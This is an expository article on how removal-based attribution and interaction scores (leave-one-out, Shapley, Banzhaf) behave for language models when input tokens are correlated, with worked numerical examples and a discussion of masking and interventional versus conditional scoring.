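# Correlated input tokens and what attribution and interaction scores say about language models

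## How removing words produces attribution and interaction scores

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a number, called an attribution score, for how much it contributed to that output. For a language model, the parts are usually tokens, which are the words and word fragments that make up the input text. An interaction score measures the part of a group of tokens' joint effect that their separate effects do not account for.

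Many of these scores are computed by removing part of the input, running the model again and comparing the outputs. The results are hard to interpret when tokens are correlated. If a prompt names both a city and its state, deleting either one may change the output very little, because the other still indicates the location. Both names would then get low scores, which would suggest that location was irrelevant, even though deleting both might have changed the answer completely.

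### Masking and the value function

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" as its running example. A sentiment classifier, which labels reviews as positive or negative, receives the sentence and returns a logit for the positive class. The logit is a raw score, before conversion to a probability, and it is above zero when the model rates positive as more likely than negative. Each of the six words is a feature, the unit that gets a score. In other work, a feature is a sentence or a whole retrieved document.

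*Explaining by Removing* (2020) reduces methods of this kind to three choices: how to remove a feature, which behaviour of the model to measure, and how to summarise the measurements. A model needs some input at every position, so removing a feature usually means masking it, or putting something else in its place. Kang and colleagues use a mask token, as does *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), which replaces "green" in "He is a green hand" with one. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) compares a method that overwrites whole sentences with end-of-sequence tokens and another that fills the gap with words predicted by a second language model, RoBERTa.

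*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity* presents its mask token as a clean baseline that adds no artificial signal, which is a strong claim for models that write text from left to right. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained to predict masked tokens, which learns to treat the mask as "no information at this position". Left-to-right models have no placeholder with such a trained meaning, as the paper points out, so a mask is just another unusual input to them.

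The second choice gives the value function $v(S)$, the number read from the model when the features in the set $S$ stay in place and the rest are masked. (In *SPEX* the set lists the masked features, while its successor, *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), lists the ones that stay.) For a classifier, $v$ is commonly a logit. For a model that generates text, researchers typically measure how probable its answer to the full prompt remains when part of the prompt is removed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), treats the value function as the answer to "what does feature absence mean?" and concludes that every attribution method makes assumptions about this.

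Kang and colleagues report that masking "never" changes the classifier's score from positive to negative. The logits below are invented to match that result. To keep the arithmetic simple, only "never", "fails" and "impress" count as features, and the other three words always stay in the input.

| Features kept | Input | $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | Her acting ____ ____ to ____ | 0 |
| never | Her acting never ____ to ____ | −1 |
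| fails | Her acting ____ fails to ____ | −2 |
| impress | Her acting ____ ____ to impress | 2 |
| never, fails | Her acting never fails to ____ | 1 |
| never, impress | Her acting never ____ to impress | −2 |
| fails, impress | Her acting ____ fails to impress | −3 |
| all three | Her acting never fails to impress | 3 |

### Scores for single tokens

The plainest summary is the leave-one-out score: mask one feature, keep all the others, and record the change. With $N$ for the full set of features,

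$$\text{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}).$$

For "never" this is 3 − (−3) = 6. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) calls the method feature ablation and notes that ablating features one at a time may not fully capture how they interact.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, was designed to divide a payout fairly among players who cooperate. Start with everything masked, uncover the features one at a time in some order, and note how much $v$ moves when feature $i$ appears. The Shapley value is the average of that movement over all possible orders. "Never" has six orders to go through. It comes first in two of them and moves the logit by −1 each time. It comes second after "fails" once (+3) and second after "impress" once (−4). In the last two orders it completes the sentence and moves the logit by +6. The average is 9/6,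 or 1.5. As a formula, with $n$ features,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\bigr].$$

The Banzhaf value uses the same differences but weights every set $T$ equally:

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}} \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \bigl[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\bigr].$$

For "never" that is (−1 + 3 − 4 + 6)/4 = 1. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) treats both values as members of one family that differ only in these weights. The difference matters more as the text gets longer. In an input of 100 features, the Shapley value gives a weight of 1/100 to the case where all 99 other features are present. The Banzhaf value gives that case a weight of $1/2^{99}$ and puts nearly all its weight on inputs with about half the features removed.

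| Feature | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | 6 | 1.5 | 1 |
| fails | 5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| impress | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

None of these words is redundant, since masking any one of them lowers the logit by at least 2 points, but the scores still disagree. "Fails" ranks second by leave-one-out and last by Shapley, and its Banzhaf score is zero. Leave-one-out tests the word only in the full sentence, where it completes a compliment. Shapley and Banzhaf also average over contexts without "never", where it is an insult. The Shapley values add up to 3, which is the difference in logit between the full sentence and the fully masked one. The other two columns lack this property.

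Exact computation needs $v$ for every subset, which means 8 readings here and 64 for all six words. The film reviews that Butler and colleagues study have 256 to 512 words, far too many for exact computation, so practitioners estimate the scores instead. The Captum software that Miglani and colleagues describe draws random orders, uncovers the features one at a time in each order, and averages the resulting changes.

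### Scores for pairs

Kang and colleagues complain that single-token methods credit "never" and "fails" with positive sentiment one by one and miss that the two words work as a double negative. The Shapley column does just that. To see the pair, compare four readings:

$$\Delta_{ij} = v(\text{both}) - v(\text{first}) - v(\text{second}) + v(\text{neither}).$$

The formula gives zero if two features simply add their effects. This fits the definition in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021), where an interaction is any non-additive effect of several features on an outcome. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) equivalently describes the formula as one feature's contribution when the other is present, minus its contribution when the other is absent. With "impress" masked, "never" contributes −1 without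 "fails" and +3 with it, so the interaction is 4. With "impress" in place, "never" contributes −4 without "fails" and +6 with it, so the interaction is 10.

So a pair has one interaction for every set of other tokens that stays in the text, and a single score has to average them. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, set out the two standard averages, which they credit to Grabisch and Roubens:

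$$I^{\text{Shapley}}_{ij} = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}(T), \qquad I^{\text{Banzhaf}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{2^{\,n-2}} \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \Delta_{ij}(T),$$

where $\Delta_{ij}(T)$ is the four-term formula with the tokens in $T$ also kept. With three features the two indices coincide, and both give "never" and "fails" an interaction of 7. From four features on they can differ, for the same reason as the single-token values: the Shapley index gives each size of $T$ the same total weight, the Banzhaf index each individual set.

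Averaging can hide an interaction. The interaction between "never" and "impress" is −3 when "fails" is masked and +3 when it is present, so both indices are exactly zero even though the two words' effects depend on each other. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example, a function of three binary inputs that returns 1 when an odd number of them are on. All three inputs matter, but none is useful without the other two. Some indices return zero for every pair, while others return plus or minus a quarter because they spread the three-way effect over pairs that have no effect of their own. The proof covers functions whose only interactions involve three or more features, and Aghilar and colleagues say that it does not extend to all data.

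### Words that go together and models that treat them as substitutes

Three different things now need separate names, because the literature often slides from one to another.

Data dependence in text means that features occur together more or less often than they would by chance. Church and Hanks (1990), in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, proposed measuring it for pairs of words with the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between how often the two occur together and how often they would by chance. Suppose that, of a million documents, 100 mention Palm Coast and 10,000 mention Florida. By chance, one document would be expected to mention both. If 64 do, the ratio is 64 and the measure is 6. Church and Hanks suggested using the measure in optical character recognition, where a scanner that cannot tell "farm" from "form" can use the neighbouring words, such as "federal"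 and "credit" in one of their examples. Larger units of text, such as documents, can also depend on each other. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) acknowledges that a step in its Shapley computation assumes independent documents, which is unrealistic when a search has collected them all to answer one query.

Redundancy and synergy are properties of a model. Two features are redundant if either alone produces most of the effect of both, and synergistic if together they produce more than the sum of their separate effects. When features are dependent in the data, a model can learn to use them redundantly, and training often favors this. *PMI-Masking* (Levine, Lenz and colleagues, 2020) found that models trained to predict randomly masked tokens rely on shallow local cues. Masking strongly associated word groups as a whole, so that the model couldn't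 predict one part from another, matched the performance of earlier masking schemes in half the training time. But a classifier that uses the city name and ignores the state name has no redundancy between them, however often the two occur together.

An interaction score is computed from a value function. Aghilar and colleagues describe the customary reading of its sign, in which positive means synergy and negative means redundancy, and reject it. One reason for caution is that the score depends on the scale used for the model's output. Suppose two words of praise each add 3 to a logit that starts at 0. Their interaction is zero on the logit scale. On the probability scale, the output is 0.50 with neither word, 0.95 with either one alone and just under 1 with both, so the interaction is about −0.41 for the same model and sentence.

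*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) argues that in models of tabular data, a negative interaction can also come from a mechanism unrelated to substitution. Suppose a rule returns 1 if at least one of two switches is on, and a coin flip replaces any switch that is removed. When both switches are on, either can substitute for the other. The average output is 3/4 with neither switch known and 1 in every other case, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 3/4 = −1/4. Now suppose the rule returns 1 only if both switches are on. When the first is on and the second is off, the second blocks the first. The average output is 1/4 with neither known, 1/2 with only the first known, and 0 whenever the second is known, so the interaction is also 0 − 1/2 − 0 + 1/4 = −1/4. In Oh's tests, interaction values alone never distinguished the two mechanisms. Labels that also used each feature's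 effect in isolation and the effect of everything else identified each mechanism about three times in four.

The value function determines how much dependence between features in the data affects a score. With a fixed mask, the four readings depend only on the model and the masked text, so word frequencies affect them only through what the model has learned. Other value functions use the data directly. Conditional scoring, for instance, averages the model's output over likely values of the missing features. Sarpong and Commey note that features must be independent for it to agree with removal that ignores those likelihoods. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, study scores for how well features predict an outcome across a whole dataset. These scores can hide both interaction and dependence. In one of their examples,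 two features neither interact nor depend on each other, and in another they do both. In both examples, either feature alone explains half the variance and the pair explains all of it. The results match because the gain from the interaction in the second example exactly cancels the loss from the overlap.

In the Captum example, Miglani and colleagues give a language model the prompt "David lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawer. His personal interests include" and compute Shapley values for the answer "golfing". The city scores 1.08 and the state 0.61. Their sample code replaces Palm Coast with Seattle and FL with WA. Computing Shapley values with these replacements means running the model on prompts that contain "Seattle, FL" and "Palm Coast, WA", combinations that are probably rare in its training data. Miglani and colleagues call city and state highly correlated and suggest treating them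 as a single feature.

Researchers disagree about what a token's score should measure when another token usually accompanies it. The score for "FL" could measure what the model does when only that token is removed, however strange the remaining text. It could instead measure the loss after likely text has filled the gap. Another option is to score "FL" and give "FL" and "Palm Coast" a separate score as a pair. The score for "FL" could also cover only what it adds to "Palm Coast", with the rest assigned to the two as a group.

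## Two tokens that always appear together, worked through

These options give different answers even with only two tokens, A and B, when every text in the training data contains both or neither. The name "Burkina Faso" comes close, since people seldom write one word without the other. Suppose a model reads a sentence and returns a score for whether it is about West Africa. With the rest of the sentence held fixed, the score is 1 when both words are present and 0 when both are masked, so v(both) = 1 and v(neither) = 0.

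These two readings do not determine the score when only one of the words is present. Four models could differ there:

- "Either suffices": one word is enough, so v(A) = v(B) = 1.
- "Both needed": one word alone has no effect, so v(A) = v(B) = 0.
- "Only A used": the model ignores B, so v(A) = 1 and v(B) = 0.
- "Weight split": each word adds half, so v(A) = v(B) = 0.5.

If masking the two words has the same effect as leaving them out, all four score 1 on ordinary text that contains the name and 0 on ordinary text that doesn't. They therefore make the same predictions on such text.

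### Scores for the four models

In the "either suffices" case, masking A leaves B in place, so the score stays at 1 and the leave-one-out score for A is 1 − 1 = 0. The Shapley value averages A's effect over the two possible orders. A raises the score from 0 to 1 when it comes first and changes nothing when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.5. The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. In the "both needed" case, masking A lowers the score from 1 to 0, so its leave-one-out score is 1. A changes nothing when it comes first and adds 1 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is again 0.5. The interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1.

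Each pair in the table gives the value for A first. With two tokens, Banzhaf values equal Shapley values because both average the same two changes, so the table has no separate column for them.

| Model | v(A), v(B) | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| either suffices | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | −1 |
| both needed | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | +1 |
| only A used | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
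| weight split | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |

Three of the four rows have a precedent in the theory of decision-making. Grabisch, Labreuche and Vansnick (2008), in *On the Extension of Pseudo-Boolean Functions for the Aggregation of Interacting Criteria*, consider a person who judges options by two criteria. They fix the same endpoints, 0 when neither criterion is satisfied and 1 when both are. If satisfying only one criterion is worth 0, they call the criteria complementary and the interaction positive. If it is worth 1, the criteria are substitutive and the interaction is negative. If it is worth one half, there is no interaction. The remaining row, "Only A used", is absent because their example makes the two criteria equally important.

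### Two zeros for a name that matters

Leave-one-out assigns zero to both words in only one of the four models, the one in which either word alone is enough for a score of 1. Someone who saw only those two zeros could easily conclude that the name had no influence on the model's score, even though masking both words would lower it from 1 to 0.

Researchers knew of this problem before large language models. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) illustrate it with a tiny network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays flat. When both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 leaves the output unchanged. The gradient, which measures the effect of a very small change to an input, is also zero. Shrikumar et al. call this saturation and address it by explaining the whole difference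 between the input and a reference input, such as all zeros.

The zeros in "either suffices" correctly indicate that neither word is necessary in the full context, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the words are irrelevant. Mohammadi (2024), in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, gives a hypothetical example in which the words "costs" and "$200" produce a value of 2, whether alone or together. Removing one word from the full prompt has no effect, yet each has a Shapley value of 1. He interprets removal as measuring whether a word is necessary in the full context, and the Shapley value as dividing up the difference between the full prompt and the masked one.

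In "both needed", the leave-one-out scores add up to 2, although the two words together changed the output by only 1. Both words are necessary, so each score is again correct as a measure of removing that word, but the scores can't be read as shares of a total.

The leave-one-out column has a different pair of numbers for every model. If masking both words gives a change of 1, then v(B) is 1 minus the score for A, and v(A) is 1 minus the score for B. But masking every pair in a text usually takes too much computation. For a text of 500 tokens, leave-one-out takes 501 runs of the model, and masking every pair as well would take another 124,750.

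Adding each word alone to the masked text is no more reliable than removing each word alone from the full text. The v(A), v(B) column shows the results, which are 1 for both words in "either suffices" but 0 for both in "both needed". Adding words one at a time therefore misses the pair that works together, while removing them that way misses the redundant pair.

Some methods look instead for the smallest part of the input that preserves the output. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) tests one such method, Extremal Perturbation, on images with two patches, either of which is enough for the exact prediction. The method mostly selected only one patch. In the "either suffices" case, the same behavior would credit "Burkina" or "Faso" and leave the other at zero, making the model look like "only A used" or the same case with B.

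### Half each, for three different reasons

The Shapley column avoids the misleading zeros, but three of its four rows are the same. To see why, let p stand for v(A) and q for v(B). Every model with the same endpoints has some p and q, and

$$\phi_A = \frac{p + (1 - q)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{p - q}{2}, \qquad \phi_B = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{p - q}{2}.$$

Only the difference between p and q appears. If the model treats the two words alike, the difference is zero and each word gets one half, whether one word alone is worth nothing, everything or something in between. Drawing more random orders would not distinguish these cases, because their exact scores are the same.

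*Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (You, 2026) uses the same numbers in a proof about two AI models that always give identical responses. Either model alone has a value of 1, and the two together also have a value of 1. Each gets a Shapley value of one half, even though an operator could switch off either one and lose nothing. The paper concludes that Shapley values cannot detect redundancy, and explains that they are meant to share rewards fairly among contributors. An equal split is a reasonable way to share credit between two interchangeable words, but two words that are useless without each other get the same split.

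Leave-one-out and Shapley scores can differ much more in longer prompts. Mohammadi gave language models a choice between a flight that costs $200 and takes five hours and one that costs $350 and takes two, and scored all 49 pieces of the prompt. For Muse Glimmer, removing one price or travel time from the full question shifted the answer by several times that item's Shapley value. He attributes this to the sparser prompts in the Shapley average, where a price on its own means little. He therefore reports the effect of removing a piece, the effect of adding it alone and its Shapley value side by side. "Both needed" shows the same pattern on a small scale, with a leave-one-out score of 1 and a Shapley value of 0.5. If five words were all needed, the scores would be 1 and 0.2.

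### What the interaction adds

In terms of p and q, the interaction is

$$I = 1 - p - q.$$

It depends on the sum of p and q, where the Shapley values depend on the difference, so the two kinds of score complement each other. Together they recover both missing readings:

$$p = \phi_A - \frac{I}{2}, \qquad q = \phi_B - \frac{I}{2}.$$

When both tokens have a Shapley value of one half, an interaction of −1 gives p = q = 1, so either token alone suffices. An interaction of +1 gives p = q = 0, so both tokens are needed.

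Of the four models, only "either suffices" has a negative interaction. The interaction is zero for "only A used", "weight split", and every other model in which p and q add up to 1. These models can be distinguished by their main effects, meaning the effect of adding each word alone to the masked text. The main effects are 1 and 0 in "only A used", and 0.5 each in "weight split". The Shapley values are the same numbers here, because without an interaction a word has the same effect whether it is added first or second. If a writer misspells "Faso", the score stays at 1 in "only A used" and may fall to 0.5 in "weight split".

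Main effects also help interpret a negative interaction. An interaction of −0.5 could come from two words that each contribute 0.75 alone, or from one that contributes 1 and another that contributes 0.5. If the output can go above 1, as a logit can, a fifth model fits the same training text with v(A) = 2 and v(B) = 0. Its interaction is 1 − 2 − 0 + 0 = −1, the same as in "either suffices". But B can't substitute for A in this model, because B has no effect alone and cancels half of A's effect when the two appear together. The Shapley values, 1.5 for A and −0.5 for B, distinguish this model from "either suffices".

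### Why ordinary text cannot identify the model

To tell the four models apart, we would need inputs that contain one token without the other, and by assumption the training data has none. All four models have the same error on every training text, so fitting the data doesn't favor any of them. Testing on new text of the same kind, or collecting more of it, doesn't help either.

A second result by You is similar but concerns whole models. Suppose an auditor has only logs of past inputs and responses, and the logs don't cover part of the range of possible inputs. Then there are two collections of models that produce identical logs, even though a particular model is redundant in one collection and not in the other. The auditor cannot tell which collection produced the logs, however many there are. The auditor can resolve this by choosing the inputs and running every model on them.

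Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, show that two equally accurate models can have very different attribution scores. They generated data with two numerical features that have a correlation of 0.85 and an outcome equal to the first feature. One model simply returned the first feature. The other did the same within a region meant to contain 99.9% of the data, but added five times the second feature outside it. Both had a test error of zero. They then computed interventional Shapley values, which remove features without regard to which values normally occur together, for 500 data points. The first feature ranked highest at every point in the simple model, but the second feature ranked highest at more than half of the points in the altered one. They built the altered model by hand to produce this result, so the experiment shows that such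 a gap is possible, but not how often ordinary training produces one.

If the data does not decide between the models, something else about the training must. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of fitting a linear model to measurements of gene activity, where many genes rise and fall together. Lasso, which penalizes the absolute size of the weights, tends to pick single genes out of a correlated group. Elastic Net also penalizes the squares of the weights and spreads the weight across the group. For two exact copies, weights of 1 and 0 have squares that add up to 1, while weights of 0.5 and 0.5 have squares that add up to 0.5, so a penalty on squares favors "weight split". The absolute sizes add up to 1 in both cases, so the Lasso penalty favors neither. Neither method could produce "either suffices" or "both needed", because a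 linear model has no interactions. A language model can have interactions. Which of the four models it resembles probably depends on its architecture and training procedure, in ways that are much harder to work out by hand.

Real text also doesn't always fit the assumption that the two words appear together. Suppose one in 10,000 texts that contain "Burkina" or "Faso" has only one of the two words. "Either suffices" and "both needed" differ by 1 on that text, or by 0.0001 on average over all 10,000. A very large training set may contain enough of these exceptions for the model to learn from them, but for a rare name there may be only a handful.

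A researcher who can run the model can measure v(A) and v(B) with two more runs, but the results depend on the mask as well as the model. Training never constrained what the model does with half of the name, so "Burkina" followed by a mask token could score differently from "Burkina" followed by a blank, and the same network could look like "either suffices" under one mask and "both needed" under another. Conditional scoring, which fills the gap with likely text, would not separate the four models at all, because the likely text is always the missing word.

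The interaction formula can also measure how strongly the two words are associated in the data. *Derivative of functions over lattices* (2007) points out that the interaction is close to a correlation if v counts cases in a dataset. If 10 of 1,000 texts contain the full name and the other 990 contain neither word, the four-term formula applied to these counts gives 10 − 0 − 0 + 990 = 1,000, the highest possible for 1,000 texts. A model trained on those texts could still have an interaction of −1, 0 or +1.

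## The case for masking tokens independently

A language model is a function from an input text to a set of output scores. Supporters of interventional scoring, which ignores how often tokens occur together, argue that an explanation should describe only this function. If changing "Faso" never changes the output, "Faso" should score zero, even though it follows "Burkina" in every training text. Interventional scoring gives the second word a score of 0 in the "only A used" model. Taufiq and colleagues call giving unused tokens a score of zero "sensitivity" and count it among the most important properties a Shapley-based score should have.

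### Why correlation should not earn credit

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) put this view in causal terms, and Rozenfeld's *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) extends their argument. They distinguish facts about the world from the inputs a model receives. David's home is a common cause of the city and state that someone types into a prompt about him, so the two are correlated. But neither input affects the other, so replacing "FL" with "WA" in the prompt leaves "Palm Coast" unchanged.

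Suppose we fix the features in a set $S$ at their values $x_S$ and want the average output of the model $f$. The notation $do(X_S = x_S)$, from Judea Pearl's work on causation, means that someone sets these values, as opposed to observing them. When the inputs don't affect each other,

$$E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})].$$

The right-hand side is the average output when the features in $S$ stay fixed and the other positions take their values from a randomly chosen example in the data. These values are drawn independently of the kept features, so "Palm Coast" can end up next to "WA". Taking them all from the same example preserves the dependence among the removed features. A fixed mask is a simpler intervention of the same kind that replaces every removed token with the same stand-in.

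Conditional scoring would average only over examples that match the kept features. Rozenfeld works out what this does to a linear model with two correlated inputs. Suppose both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is $\rho$, and the model returns the first input and ignores the second. The interventional Shapley values are $x_1$ and 0. The conditional ones are

$$\phi_1 = x_1 - \frac{\rho}{2}x_2, \qquad \phi_2 = \frac{\rho}{2}x_2.$$

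With a correlation of 0.85, $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 1.5$, the first input gets an attribution of 0.36 and the second gets 0.64, even though the model uses only the first.

The 0.64 is an average over the two orders of adding the inputs. If the second input is added first, the expected output rises from 0 to 0.85 × 1.5 = 1.275, because a high second input suggests a high first one. If it is added after the first input, the output doesn't change. Rozenfeld points out that the first order gives the right answer if the second input causes the first, and the other order gives the right answer if the first causes the second. Averaging them assumes a bit of both, although neither input causes the other. He concludes that the conditional approach is fundamentally flawed. This is convincing if a score is meant to predict the effect of changing the second input, since the output would stay the same, but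 less convincing if the score is only meant to measure how much information the second input gives about the output.

Conditional scores also depend on how many copies of a feature we count. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) considers features A and B and then adds C, an exact copy of B. With two features, A's score gives equal weight to its effect alone and its effect alongside B. Adding C changes these weights to one third and two thirds. If A contributes 1 alone and nothing alongside B, its score falls from 1/2 to 1/3, even if the model ignores C. When the model ignores C, interventional scores for A and B would stay the same. This matters for text, where a city, a state and a postcode may carry much the same information.

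Kumar and colleagues also describe a reason to credit features that a model ignores. In redlining, lenders discriminate by neighborhood, which serves as a proxy for race. If a model used only the neighborhood, race would have an interventional score of zero. This score correctly describes the function, but an auditor who looked only at it would miss the discrimination.

### Text that the model never saw

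The main objection to interventional scoring is that it tests the model on out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike anything in its training data. Rozenfeld gives the example of a person under 16 with a driver's license. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with three features, where the third is always the product of the first two. Keeping the first two and drawing the third from another example almost always breaks this rule. Training did not cover such inputs, so the model's output depends on how it happens to extrapolate.

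"Burkina" without "Faso" is a similar case, and computing the standard scores produces many such inputs. When a Shapley computation uncovers tokens one at a time, an average of one third of its readings include exactly one of any two given tokens. The share is half for the Banzhaf value. If a text has ten inseparable pairs, at least one pair is split in about 90% of the Shapley readings and 99.9% of the Banzhaf readings.

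Kumar and colleagues describe how, in 2020, Slack and co-authors built models that discriminated on a protected feature when the input looked like real data, but behaved differently on the unnatural inputs that a popular Shapley method generates. According to Taufiq and colleagues, the resulting scores gave no credit to the protected feature, even though the models relied on it alone for real data. Someone has to design a model to behave this way, but the example shows that the argument for interventional scoring has a condition. The score depends on the whole function, including how the model behaves on inputs that don't ordinarily occur, so a token is sure to get zero only if the model ignores it on those inputs too.

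Masking can make a language model's input unfamiliar in two ways. Replacing "Faso" in "Burkina Faso" with a special token splits the pair, as an ordinary word like "Nights" would, but it also adds a symbol that may never have appeared in the middle of a sentence.

### What a mask means to different models

Encoders such as BERT are trained to predict masked tokens. Such a model can see "Burkina" followed by a mask and learn to predict "Faso", so it has already processed half-masked names. This answers much of the objection, but the training usually hides only around 15% of the tokens in a text, while a Shapley computation hides more than half of the features in about half of its model evaluations. Developers also usually fine-tune an encoder on complete texts before using it as a classifier, so the classifier may never have learned to label text that contains masks.

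Masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in masks, come closer to what the scores require. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, their training masks each token with a probability that varies from 0 to 1. If training draws that probability uniformly, every number of masked tokens is equally likely, and the Shapley value also gives each number equal weight. Steerling-8B, the diffusion model the paper introduces, processes text in blocks, so it may match the Shapley weighting less closely.

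Training that makes masks familiar to a model also changes what the scores measure, because it removes much of the difference between masking and conditional scoring. To predict well from "Burkina" and a mask, the model has to infer the likely missing words. If it learned to do this perfectly, its output would equal the average over those words, and masking would give the same result as conditional scoring. Taufiq and colleagues mention a method by Frye and co-authors that uses this deliberately, training a second model on masked inputs to estimate conditional averages.

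Autoregressive models, which predict each token from the ones before it, normally train on text without masks. Papers from 2026 disagree about whether masking works for them. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) and *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* use the same words to defend their mask token as a clean baseline when it replaces a word at the embedding level. The two papers share four authors, so this should count as one argument rather than two independent findings.

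*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues instead that a removal score is valid only if the model was trained on inputs with the kind of gap that removal creates. Otherwise, the change in output reflects extrapolation. The paper names zero vectors, random tokens and arbitrary masks as common replacements that have this problem. Ordinary autoregressive models are not trained on inputs with such gaps, so their removal scores do not meet this condition.

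The models in the first two papers are all of this type. The prompt sensitivity study covers 50 open models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and InternLM families, and Wang and colleagues study GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA. The appendix to the prompt sensitivity study lists what the authors actually used as masks:

| Models | Stand-in for a removed word |
|---|---|
| Llama 2, Mistral, InternLM2 | the token for unknown words |
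| Llama 3 | a reserved token, used as padding |
| most Qwen models, OLMo 2 | the end-of-text token |
| Qwen3 8B and 14B | a padding token for images |

In training, none of these tokens marks a missing word. An end-of-text token normally marks the boundary between two documents, so replacing "green" with one in "He is a green hand" could suggest that a new document begins with "hand". Models normally skip padding tokens, and a reserved token may never occur in training. Replacing embeddings instead of tokens doesn't solve this. An embedding is the vector that a model looks up for each token, so replacing a word's vector with the end-of-text vector gives the model the same input as replacing the word with the end-of-text token.

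The choice of stand-in could also affect comparisons between models. The prompt sensitivity study reports that larger models in a series are less sensitive to changes in the prompt. In its Qwen3 series, the models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 32 billion parameters have one stand-in, and the models with 8 and 14 billion have another. Some of the difference in sensitivity between the two groups could therefore come from the stand-in.

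Both papers support their claim by describing the faults of other methods, such as the grey or black dots that average and zero values produce in images, but neither offers measurements. The prompt sensitivity study also relies on a proof that a few interactions can reproduce the model's output on all masked inputs. One of the proof's conditions is that the model performs well on masked inputs, which is close to what the critics dispute.

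The study changed details of the prompt's format, such as capital letters and separators, and compared the interactions before and after. Even in examples where the model's answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the large interactions switched sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. The study interprets this as hidden instability in the models, but erratic responses to masked text could produce the same result. An interaction between two words combines four model outputs, while one between ten words combines 1,024. If each output had an independent error of the same typical size, the error in the ten-word interaction would be 16 times as large. Interactions among many words were indeed the least stable, but the results don't show which explanation is right. The calculation is also only a rough guide, because the study's method adjusts the interactions to make most of them small.

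Another solution is to train the model on masks. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen and co-authors did this during fine-tuning. The paper extends the idea to pretraining, which it says should give stronger guarantees. Someone who wants to explain an existing autoregressive model can fine-tune a copy with masks, but the scores will describe the copy rather than the original.

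### Masks, deletions and blank embeddings

Deleting a token and closing the gap avoids special symbols, but how natural the remaining text looks depends on the token. Removing "never" from "Her acting never fails to impress" reverses the meaning but leaves a fluent sentence, "Her acting fails to impress". Removing "fails" instead leaves "Her acting never to impress", and a low output for that text might reflect its broken grammar as much as the loss of "fails". Deletion also moves every later token one position earlier, which can itself affect the output.

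Replacing a token with a blank embedding, such as a vector of zeros or the average of all token vectors, leaves the other tokens in their positions. But this vector probably doesn't match any token in the vocabulary, so the model wasn't trained on it. The prompt sensitivity study rejects zero and average values for this reason, but the same criticism applies to a reserved token whose vector was never adjusted in training.

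An ordinary replacement word is familiar to the model but has its own meaning. If "Seattle" replaces "Palm Coast", the score measures the difference between the two cities, so "Palm Coast" would get a low score if the model associates golf with both. Averaging over many replacement cities makes the score depend less on any one of them but requires more runs. The causal argument directly supports this averaged version, since its equation averages over values from the data.

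A token that the model ignores entirely would score zero under any of these methods that keeps the other tokens in place. But a model might treat "FL" and "WA" identically in some prompt and still react strongly to an end-of-text token in the same position. The score would then be zero if "WA" replaced "FL", but nonzero if the end-of-text token were used as the mask.

### What only unnatural inputs can reveal

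Defenders of interventional scoring reply that only unnatural inputs can show how a model treats each token, as with the four models of "Burkina Faso". Rozenfeld regards extrapolation as a practical problem caused by sparse data or by models that extrapolate badly. He thinks researchers can often at least partly fix it, whereas conditional scoring is flawed in principle.

Taufiq and colleagues propose ManifoldShap to keep the causal argument while avoiding unnatural inputs. The method sets the kept features by hand, fills in the rest as interventional scoring does, and discards any combination outside the region of inputs that resemble the data. In practice, a second model can learn to recognize that region. They prove that changes to the model being explained cannot affect the scores if those changes are outside the region, so the trick that Slack and co-authors used would fail.

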